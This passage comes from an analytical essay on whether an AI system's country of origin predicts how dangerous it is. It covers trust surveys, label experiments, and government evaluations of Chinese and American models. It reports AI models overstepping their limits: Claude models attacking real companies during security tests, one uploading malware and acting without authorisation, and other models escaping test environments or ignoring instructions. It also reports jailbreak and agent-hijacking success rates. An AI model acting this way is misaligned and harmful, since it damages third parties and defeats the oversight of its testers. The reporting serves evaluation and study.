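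A five-point trust scale can miss distinctions that appear in the Shanghai interviews in Melbourne Asia Review. The student who switched between DeepSeek and ChatGPT did not trust either system more overall. She might have rated both a 3, which would have made her look like someone with no opinion. A question about willingness to share one's "emotional state" with a chatbot also leaves out which government might be monitoring the conversation.

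The researchers suggest, though the survey did not test this, that people who trust the government see the limits on what a Chinese chatbot will discuss as protection. In the interviews, the lawyer who complained of stock answers saw the same limits as a reason for distrust. If both reactions are common, stricter limits could raise some people's trust in a chatbot and lower others'.

### Why distrust is a poor stand-in for danger

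Each of these studies recorded an opinion that may be related to danger, but a low rating could have other causes in every case.

| Study | What people rated | What a low rating could mean besides danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's poll | Models, grouped by country | The models are unfamiliar, or people would rather support their own |
| Pew Research Center | A government or the European Union, as regulator | Its rules are too weak, too strict or badly enforced |
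| The survey in Stanford HAI's report | People's own government, as regulator | People dislike the party in power |
| *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* | Two named chatbots | The chatbot has faults, or its answers seem cold |
| Melbourne Asia Review's interviews | Whatever the person chose to talk about, from chatbots to governments | Its answers are evasive |

Trust in regulators is the least direct measure of how dangerous people think an AI system is. A German who thinks Chinese authorities control chatbots too tightly would say China cannot be trusted to regulate AI, and so would a German who thinks they regulate companies too little. The first may expect censored answers and the second reckless agents, but Pew would count them together. A person could also doubt American regulation while thinking American companies build safe models without it.

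A high trust rating can also hide a belief that a system is dangerous. An American may trust Anthropic and its models completely and still think that Claude Mythos, the model that China's security minister complained about, is among the most dangerous systems in the world, because it could do so much damage if criminals stole it. This person would name the United States if asked which country's models they trust. The "vigilant trust" that researchers found in the Chinese survey of more than 10,000 people is a similar mixture of trust and concern.

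These results make it hard to separate trust in a company from trust in its chatbot. *Institutional Trust* described DeepSeek to respondents as an assistant made by "the DeepSeek AI team", so a user who distrusted the firm and a user who distrusted the chatbot would have given the same answer. The questionnaire named OpenAI separately from ChatGPT, but respondents still rated only the chatbot. Someone who admired ChatGPT but feared what OpenAI might do with her messages had to express both views in a single rating.

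## Experiments that change only the country label

The main weakness of comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT is that the two chatbots differ in more than nationality. In a label experiment, researchers avoid this problem by giving everyone the same system and randomly choosing which country to tell each person it comes from.

Suppose 400 people use the same chatbot, and a coin toss decides whether each person reads that it is American or Chinese. The two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of Republicans, programmers and anxious people, and the chatbot will make the same sorts of mistakes with both. If the people who read "Chinese" trust it less, by more than chance would produce, the label must be the reason.

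Like the vaccine experiment, this design can't show why the label matters. It also can't show that people are wrong to react to the label, because they don't know it is false, and a real Chinese chatbot might have the faults they expect. Because only the label changes, the design leaves out anything people would notice while using a real foreign system.

### One chatbot under two flags

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind on AI so far. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of American adults matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person gave an opinion on one of two claims, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The scale ran from 0 to 100 with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side.

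Participants then read an introduction to a newly released chatbot, described to some as DiscoveryAI, a product of American innovation, and to others as ZhengheAI, a product of Chinese innovation. Both were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot right after reading the introduction, before using it. They then debated it for three rounds, while it followed hidden instructions to argue against their views. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and rated how objective the chatbot had been. The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall its name or country, which left 403.

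The debates raised average agreement with the chatbot's side from 25.4 to 35.8, on a scale where 100 means full agreement. The table shows the effect of the country label. A Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence that the label had no effect, and one below 3 as weak evidence of this.

| What the researchers measured | When | Effect of the Chinese label | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
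| Human-like trust | Before the debate | Lower by 0.26 standard deviations | Not reported |
| Functionality trust | Before the debate | None found | 20 |
| Movement in what people wrote | During the debate | None found | 20 |
| Counter-arguments | During the debate | Slightly fewer, inconclusive | 1.5 |
| Change of opinion | After the debate | None found | 12 |
| Perceived objectivity | After the debate | None found | 9 |

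The two kinds of trust come from one questionnaire with eleven statements. Its designers originally meant it to measure whether people believe a system is competent, means well and has integrity. In this sample, the answers about meaning well and integrity were almost perfectly correlated (0.966 after adjusting for measurement error), so the researchers combined them into human-like trust and kept competence separate as functionality trust. Participants could therefore think that a Chinese chatbot would do its job as well as an American one and still doubt that it cared about them.

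A difference of 0.26 standard deviations is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read the American label will score higher on human-like trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

The researchers expected people high in collective narcissism to resist the Chinese chatbot most. These people did change their minds less, but equally so under both labels, perhaps because they dislike losing arguments. The Bayes factor against any extra resistance to the Chinese chatbot was almost 20. This does not fit well with the idea that a sense of national grievance makes people suspicious of foreign AI in particular, though debates about social media do little to provoke that grievance.

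The transcripts contain little sign of hidden hostility. Another AI model, which was not shown the labels, rated each of the participants' 1,209 messages. With both chatbots, concessions roughly tripled after the first round. Only 10 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin: 4 of the 543 sent to the "American" one and 6 of the 666 sent to the "Chinese" one.

Those message counts imply groups of 181 and 222 people, a more uneven split than random assignment usually gives. This may be chance, but if most of the 40 people dropped for poor recall had read the American label, the groups would have started almost equal, and the people who paid least attention to the label would be missing mainly from that group.

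The experiment also changed slightly more than the country. "ZhengheAI" is harder for most Americans to pronounce than "DiscoveryAI", and the name alone might make a chatbot seem less friendly. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so no participant experienced the style or values of a model that a Chinese company had trained. Liu and colleagues add that China didn't stand to gain from winning the argument on either topic, whereas it might in a debate about Taiwan.

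The mirror-image experiment was not run in China for lack of money and time. Access to AI models can be another obstacle. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) planned to include a Chinese sample in its ten-country project but dropped it because the researchers could not reach their AI model from China.

### How much "no effect" rules out

An ordinary significance test can't show that a country label has no effect. It checks whether a difference is too big to blame on chance, and a small study will often miss a real one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose the smallest difference they care about, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger.

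Liu and colleagues tested whether the difference in persuasion between the two labels was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study had a good chance of detecting. It passed narrowly (p = 0.037, against a threshold of 0.05). That bound is about 5 points on the 100-point opinion scale, and the debates moved people by only about 10. So the test rules out a Chinese label that halves the chatbot's persuasive effect, but the study could easily have missed one that cut it by a quarter.

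The chosen limit is also slightly wider than the effect on human-like trust, which was 0.26. With 0.26 as the limit, the persuasion result would have just failed the test (p of about 0.06), so the survey answers can't quite rule out an effect on persuasion as large as the effect on trust. The transcripts support a null result more firmly, because the shift in what people wrote passed the test even with a limit of 0.20.

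A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each one predicted the data. The factor of 12 for persuasion means the results were about 12 times as probable if the label has no effect as if it has one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 92% sure that there is no effect.

That figure depends on what counts as an effect. The approximation used in this experiment allows for very large effects, which nobody expects from a few words about nationality, and this favors "no effect". With 403 people, the Bayes factor for no effect cannot exceed about 20, even if the two groups behave identically. For human-like trust, the same approximation makes the data only about 1.5 times as probable if the label matters as if it does not. The experiment's one clear difference is therefore less secure than its p-value of 0.009 suggests and needs replication.

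### Where a label changes what people choose

Other studies have found larger effects of origin on what people choose to use or allow. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026) reports four studies of whether consumers adopt content produced by a domestic or a foreign AI. People preferred the domestic AI for content about their own country but had no preference between the two for content about foreign countries.

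Loyalty would not produce that pattern, since a loyal person should also choose the domestic chatbot for a guide to Rome. Hostility to the foreign system's country should carry over to that task too. Shen and colleagues trace the preference to a belief that domestic AI handles domestic matters better, and they found that the domestic advantage shrank when the foreign system tried to adapt to the local market. On this account, people treat the label as a sign of quality. It may be an accurate one, since a chatbot tested mainly on local users may well make fewer mistakes about local tax rules.

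This seems to contradict the finding that a Chinese label does not affect functionality trust. But participants in the American experiment rated competence in general, and neither debate topic required local knowledge. An American could think a Chinese chatbot is very competent and still not ask it about local matters, such as which documents to take to the county clerk.

Edmund Cheng's project, *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, which he presented at a seminar in July 2026, comes closer to the national rivalry itself. It combines three studies:

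- An analysis of social media discussions about a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Stories of being victimised, which began with the sanctions, spread into judgments of the foreign AI, while people discussed the domestic AI in terms of breakthroughs and pride.
- A survey experiment, registered in advance, in which messages about a technological threat to the nation lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI.
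- A label experiment that attributes one model, with its performance held constant, to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community.

Cheng concludes from the three together that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. The talk's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the label matters.

The third label, "open-source", is the most useful part of the design because it separates a bonus for the home country from a penalty for the rival. Suppose people rate the model 7 out of 10 when it is labeled domestic, 6 when it is labeled open-source and 3 when it is labeled as the rival's (invented figures). The bonus is 1 point and the penalty is 3, whereas two labels would show only a gap of 4. "Open-source" is not quite neutral, though. It implies that anyone can inspect the model, which is a reason to trust it, and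 that nobody in particular is responsible for it, which is a reason not to.

Cheng's second study changes how threatened people feel but not the system's label. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports a related experiment, in which reminding Chinese internet users of the AI race with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to give personal data to private companies. The researchers think nationalism probably explains the change. If so, rivalry can make people less careful about technology at home as well as more suspicious of technology from abroad, and a survey taken during a trade dispute could pick up both effects.

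### Origin and sophistication

People might welcome advanced technology from their own country but fear it from a rival. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu ran an experiment on this trade-off between economic benefit and national security. Participants read about a technology that was either among the most advanced or average, and that belonged to their own country, a friendly foreign country or a foreign competitor. They then said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The example text calls the foreign owner a competitor without naming China, which removes any feelings about Chinese food, history or manufacturing.

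Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China. In a pilot with 199 Americans, they measured average support for encouraging use, with higher numbers meaning more encouragement.

| Technology | Domestic | Friendly country | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Most advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Greater sophistication did not change support for domestic technology but lowered support for foreign technology by 0.3. The drop was the same size for a competitor's technology as for a friendly country's, whereas fear of a hostile state's abilities should produce a larger drop for the competitor's. People may instead dislike depending on any foreign country for something important.

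The pilot is too small to support many further conclusions. If the groups were equal in size, each average in the table would come from about 33 people, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.3 between two such groups. The penalty for foreign ownership was still large enough to detect, at least in the simpler of the two analyses.

Germans seem to react similarly to friendly countries. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes an experiment on the data centres that run AI. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. The United States is Germany's ally, so people don't object only to rivals. However, both experiments measured support, which can fall because of concerns about jobs, pride or dependence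 even when nobody feels in danger.

### Why trust moves and persuasion does not

These results suggest that a country label changes the trust people report more easily than it changes their behavior. But origin also affected which AI content consumers adopted and which vaccines Americans chose in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues. The firmest null result is on persuasion, and it has three plausible explanations.

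One possible explanation is that people stop relying on the label once they have direct experience of the chatbot. Before the debate, participants knew almost nothing about ZhengheAI except that it was Chinese. Ten minutes later they had seen it argue politely and sensibly. Studies of ordinary products also found that origin counted for less when people had the product in front of them. This would also explain why the only clear effect of the label appeared before anyone had used the chatbot.

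However, Liu and colleagues did not ask about trust again after the debate, so nobody knows whether the gap closed. They did ask about objectivity afterwards, and the difference was neither statistically significant nor small enough to pass the equivalence test. Other research shows that labels can affect people's judgments even when they can examine the content for themselves. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and the AI label lowered the average quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, found that labels about who had written a comment influenced even people who knew a lot about AI and used it often. Both studies compared AI labels with human labels, and the effect of a country label may fade faster or more slowly.

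The measures also differ, and this explanation has better support. The same people rated functionality trust and human-like trust at the same time, and the label affected only one of them. Experience can't explain that difference, because the participants had none. It therefore matters what a question asks about. People can weigh an argument about social media without knowing whether its source means well, but they can't check in the same way what happens to their messages after they send them. Persuasion may therefore be one of the outcomes that human-like trust affects least.

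Research on AI labels has found something similar. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points, and the labels did not change this effect, even though most participants believed them, as Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. The labels made no difference even though participants only read a message, which gave them less experience to outweigh the label than a conversation would have.

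A label can make an argument less persuasive if it suggests that the argument is slanted. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which a chatbot that seemed politically biased was less persuasive, and speculate that China feels more remote to most Americans than the opposing political party does.

The last explanation is that the samples are too small, which is true for small effects. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Chinese users rated DeepSeek's competence 0.13 standard deviations above ChatGPT's, and the researchers could detect a gap that small partly because all 405 people rated both chatbots. In the American experiment, each person saw only one label, so it would have missed a gap of that size about three times in four. It could therefore have missed a modest effect on functionality trust. But sample size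 can't explain why human-like trust changed and functionality trust did not, because the same 403 people gave both ratings. The larger study of AI labels also found no effect on persuasion.

### Nobody has asked about danger

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have presented people with the same AI system under different country labels and asked how dangerous it is, or which of two such systems is more dangerous. None appears to have measured, for each label, whether people expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The closest is the pilot by Zhang and Zu, which asked about a technology's effects on security, including risk, as a possible reason for wanting to restrict it.

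The results on trust allow a guess about what such an experiment would find. The Chinese label lowered people's view of the chatbot's intentions but did not change their view of its ability, and a threat depends on both. So a Chinese label should make people more worried about spying, propaganda or sabotage. It should affect their worries about accidents less, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because those depend mostly on competence. If people also rated the Chinese system as more accident-prone, the label's effect would be spreading from one kind of harm to another, much as the affect heuristic predicts.

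## When origin is evidence of danger

A real Chinese chatbot differs from an American one in ways that a relabelled copy of GPT-4o does not, and some of those differences matter for safety. The argument for counting origin as evidence of danger has four premises:

- The developer answers to a state.
- The state may be hostile to the user or the user's country.
- The state's power reaches the system's data or conduct.
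- The resulting harm is greater than the harm to expect from a domestic system.

The House Homeland Security Committee makes a version of this argument about Chinese models. It says that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. These two claims cover the first premise and part of the third, but the conclusion that the foreign system is more dangerous follows only if the other premises are also true.

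### Testing the premises

Every developer answers to some state, so that fact alone is little evidence that a system is dangerous. States differ in how much they can demand and in whether anyone can object. A 2023 Chinese law requires the output of generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told the magazine that nobody can appeal against such censorship, whereas restrictions on American models are at least in principle open to public debate.

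American companies also work closely with their government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with American models that ran with some of their makers' safeguards disabled. The public cannot get those versions, so a Chinese reader could fairly take the government's access to them as a sign that the American companies answer to it.

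A state can be hostile to one country and not to another, and Americans have some evidence that China is hostile to theirs. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. That is evidence of hostility to American companies more than to their users. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more serious case, an espionage operation by a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. But the group used Claude, so a hostile state can still choose an American system as its tool.

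The third premise depends mostly on where the system runs. If users type into a Chinese company's app, the state can go to the company for their messages. If they download the weights, neither the company nor the state can change their copy afterwards. The remaining risk comes from training, which could have left a political slant or a hidden fault in the model. The committee worries that ordinary tests could miss such differences. They could, but that worry applies equally to American models unless there is some reason to think Chinese developers hide more.

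People tend to skip the last premise, which compares the danger from a foreign government with the danger from one's own. A government that wants to hurt a particular person can usually do it more easily at home, where it has police and courts. An American engineer with military secrets has far more to fear from Beijing than from Washington, but an American hiding income from the tax office has more to fear from Washington. The Shanghai student reasoned this way when she took her complaint about her university to ChatGPT, although she would presumably agree that the American government is less friendly to China than her own.

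### The same argument in Shanghai and Berlin

A Chinese user of ChatGPT can make the same argument in reverse, since OpenAI answers to the US government, the United States and China are rivals, and American courts can reach the servers that store the messages. In *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (虎嗅网, 2026), published on a Chinese business news site, Chinese editors introduce a translation of an American report on the dangers of Chinese AI. They argue that the United States can use the world's dependence on its software as a weapon, and give the example of limits on Russia's use of some American software and information services after the war in Ukraine began.

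The threat of being cut off from a foreign AI system is not one of the six routes to harm, since the system does nothing wrong and just stops working. For Europeans, it is probably the strongest argument from origin, because their countries are American allies and have little reason to expect American sabotage. The Council of the EU acknowledges in an action plan that frontier AI capabilities are mainly developed outside the Union. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could beat humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, but by September the EU's cybersecurity agency had only got as far as testing a Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

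Chinese open-weight models may offer some insurance against this, because a copy that a German company has already downloaded would keep working, while it couldn't count on either country's online services. But Küsters's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* responds to a similar argument in The Economist by saying that the choice of partner raises basic security questions. Beijing may also withdraw its best models. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reported that the talks on limits covered open models as well as closed ones, though any rules might apply only to future releases.

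An American and a Chinese user can each correctly rank the other country's chatbot as more dangerous, because some harms depend on which state is hostile to the user. Other harms are the same for every user. If attackers can hijack one agent in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, the first is more dangerous in this respect wherever it is used. Someone who ranks agents' vulnerability to hijacking by nationality is either using origin to guess at quality or judging a different harm.

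### What origin predicts, route by route

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025, and its findings are the most detailed public evidence on several of the routes. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Models | Date of results | Capability | Safeguards, security and slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Much easier to hijack and misuse; four times as many misleading party narratives |
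| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in other languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | No results published |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to an OpenAI model from December 2025 | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best American models on cyberattacks | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

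A system's origin is most informative about which government could access its users' data. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that the company stores personal data in China, so the Chinese government could access messages sent through its app. That risk doesn't apply to a downloaded copy of the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open weights.

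Origin also predicts slanted answers fairly well, according to evidence from several countries. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes three European assessments that also found Chinese models slanted: one by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, one by the non-profit Policy Genome and one with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The Estonian service found that DeepSeek hid key information when asked about Estonia's security.

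Slant in DeepSeek R1 is easy to miss because the model rarely refuses to answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked it more than 600 politically sensitive questions, and it refused fewer than 2% of them, but in over 11% of cases its answer did not match its own written reasoning or the question. Slant can also vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a Taiwanese reader using the model in Chinese would see more slant than an American using it in English.

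CAISI's test counts only Chinese Communist Party talking points, so it could not detect an American slant. A Chinese user who suspects ChatGPT of one would need a different test, with questions about American foreign policy and someone other than CAISI to decide which answers are misleading.

Weak safeguards are a less clear case. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did considerably better, refusing most malicious requests about hacking with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building attacks step by step, without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

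Much of this gap has to do with openness. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed already circulate, whereas a closed model's owner can watch for misuse and ban users. Openness probably isn't the whole explanation. The American models CAISI used for comparison in 2025 included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and TechRepublic reported that American models complied with only 5 to 12% of requests. If that range covers gpt-oss, OpenAI had trained an open model to refuse much more reliably than DeepSeek had.

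Agent hijacking shows how quickly a generalisation about a country can go out of date. In September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Ten months later, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none of them worked. When the agency used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison favours the American models, which ran through their makers' online services with extra protections switched on, while the Chinese models ran on CAISI's servers with none added. This setup fairly represents a company that hosts the model itself without adding protections, but it is a less fair test of what Chinese developers can build.

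A model's country of origin is a good predictor of whether a rival's military will use it, and testing the model doesn't help predict this. A Chinese developer is much more likely than an American one to help China's army, and a Chinese citizen has equally good reason to associate American models with the American armed forces. For most users, this is a reason not to fund a company and only indirectly a reason to think that its chatbot will harm them.

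The remaining route to danger is a capable agent acting against its users' wishes. There is very little evidence that a system's national origin predicts whether it will do this, and the best-documented cases involve American systems.

### When the domestic system is the greater hazard

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also noted that OpenAI had just reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

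*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines Anthropic's own cases, which by then numbered four. In each one, an outside partner had set Claude an exercise that involved breaking into a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

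Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and shown biased reasoning by dismissing evidence that the internet was real. Nothing in its pre-release audits had pointed to behaviour this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack, and it found no sign that the models tried to hide what they did.

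In a fifth incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while UK AISI was testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't account for this incident.

The known cases don't show that American agents are more reckless than Chinese ones, because companies had to look for these cases and publish them. Anthropic found the first three of its four by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis matched published safety results to only 31 of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have tested more in private. Chinese models also show signs of similar trouble.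 The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The incidents do establish that a domestic origin offers little protection on this route, and that the same bad judgment is more harmful in a more capable system. An agent that misreads its instructions but lacks the skill to break into anything does no damage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates the capability gap in mid-2026. On a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, the strongest American models took full control of the test program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.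 If an American model and Kimi K3 both ignored a boundary, the American model would be much more dangerous.

The gap between the best open-weight models and the leading models has been shrinking. UK AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Barry reached a similar conclusion for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

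Misuse by criminals can reverse the order again. In an invented example, a closed domestic model refuses or blocks 99% of criminals, and half of the rest succeed. An open foreign model blocks nobody, but only 10% of criminals succeed with it. If 1,000 criminals try each model, 5 succeed with the domestic one and 100 with the foreign one. The foreign model is therefore the greater risk, although the domestic model is the greater hazard. If someone stole the domestic model's weights and removed its safeguards, 500 of the 1,000 criminals would succeed with it, making it the greater risk as well.

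Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison deserves some caution because the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Criminals and spies misuse American systems as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted over about nine months. It could disrupt them because the attackers had to use its service. Nobody can do the same for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, including an American one.

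### Whether to believe an American tester

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has a stake in the result. When the agency published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim is much broader than the tests support. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results are no evidence about French or Japanese models and only weak evidence about other Chinese ones.

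The more serious worry is that the agency's interests could affect the results themselves, through its choice of models and questions or through test conditions such as running American models with their makers' protections on. However, CAISI describes its conditions in enough detail for critics to object to them. It also committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4, and it reproduced some of the developer's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

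Some of CAISI's findings also contradict the government's position on Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American reference model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Lutnick was also unlikely to welcome its finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have left out these last two results, so they deserve more trust than findings that support the government's position.

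Evaluators outside the United States broadly agree with CAISI on slant and on cyber capability. The Japanese results also show how much an honest mistake can change a score. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 software flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On the first run it scored 0.61 out of 16, below its predecessor, which would have made the Chinese model look harmless. The testers checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work for scoring. After they corrected three settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, its predecessor 3.37 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 5.22.

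Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at about 8.7 using one attempt per task, and CAISI scored it at about 9.8 using the best of three. This agreement between a Chinese company and an American agency doesn't settle the matter, because neither had much reason to report a low score. A high one is good advertising for Z.ai and helps CAISI warn about the model. Chinese companies and CAISI disagree when their interests differ. For example, DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 about 2 months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it 8 months behind.

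The foreign agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Britain, Japan, Estonia and Sweden are all American allies. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are testing Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and comparable work from India or Brazil would be even more useful. CAISI's hijacking figures matter most to the ranking but have little outside confirmation. Anyone can check them, because the weights are public. A laboratory in Beijing could download DeepSeek R1-0528, run similar attacks and publish a rebuttal. Outsiders cannot check claims about a closed American model in that way.

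### How far a test should move the ranking

An AI system's origin can be reasonable evidence of danger before anyone tests the system, but the test result can still outweigh it. Bayes' rule shows how much the result should change the estimate of danger. The numbers here are illustrative.

Before any testing, someone might think a foreign system has a 60% chance of having weak security and a domestic one a 30% chance. A security test fails 90% of weak systems and 20% of strong ones. Among 100 foreign systems, 6 weak ones and 32 strong ones would then pass, so a foreign system that passes has about a 16% chance of being weak. Among 100 domestic systems, 27 weak ones and 14 strong ones would fail, so a domestic system that fails has about a 66% chance of being weak.

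| Chance that the system is weak | Foreign | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 60% | 30% |
| After it passes | 16% | 5% |
| After it fails | 87% | 66% |

If the foreign system passes and the domestic one fails, the ranking reverses: the foreign system's figure falls from 60 to 16, and the domestic one's rises from 30 to 66. If both pass or both fail, the foreign system still looks worse. Origin therefore still has some value as evidence after testing, and a person who prefers the domestic system when the results are equal is not making a mistake.

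A person would have to have been about 94% sure beforehand that the foreign system was weak to keep ranking it as worse after it passed and the domestic one failed. A strong system is eight times as likely to pass as a weak one (80% versus 10%), so a pass divides the odds of weakness by eight. The domestic system's odds of weakness after failing are 27 to 14. The foreign system's odds must therefore have started above eight times that, about 15.4 to 1, or 94%. Few people could defend that much certainty based on country of origin alone, given how differently DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 behaved.

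The domestic system's failure is enough to reverse the ranking, even if a Chinese model might hide its faults from the test, as the committee argues. If the test revealed nothing about the foreign system, that system's chance of weakness would stay at 60%, still below the domestic system's 66%. To keep the original ranking, a critic would also have to distrust the domestic failure, and an American agency has no obvious motive for failing an American system.

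Closed American models still held out longer than GLM-5.2 against new hijacking attacks, but GLM-5.2's results narrow the gap. They also make Chinese origin weaker evidence that an untested model is insecure. Anyone who had taken the DeepSeek figures as typical of China should now expect more variety. The calculation covers only weak security. A foreign system that passed the security tests would be no less likely to send its users' messages to a foreign government.

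### One model in three places

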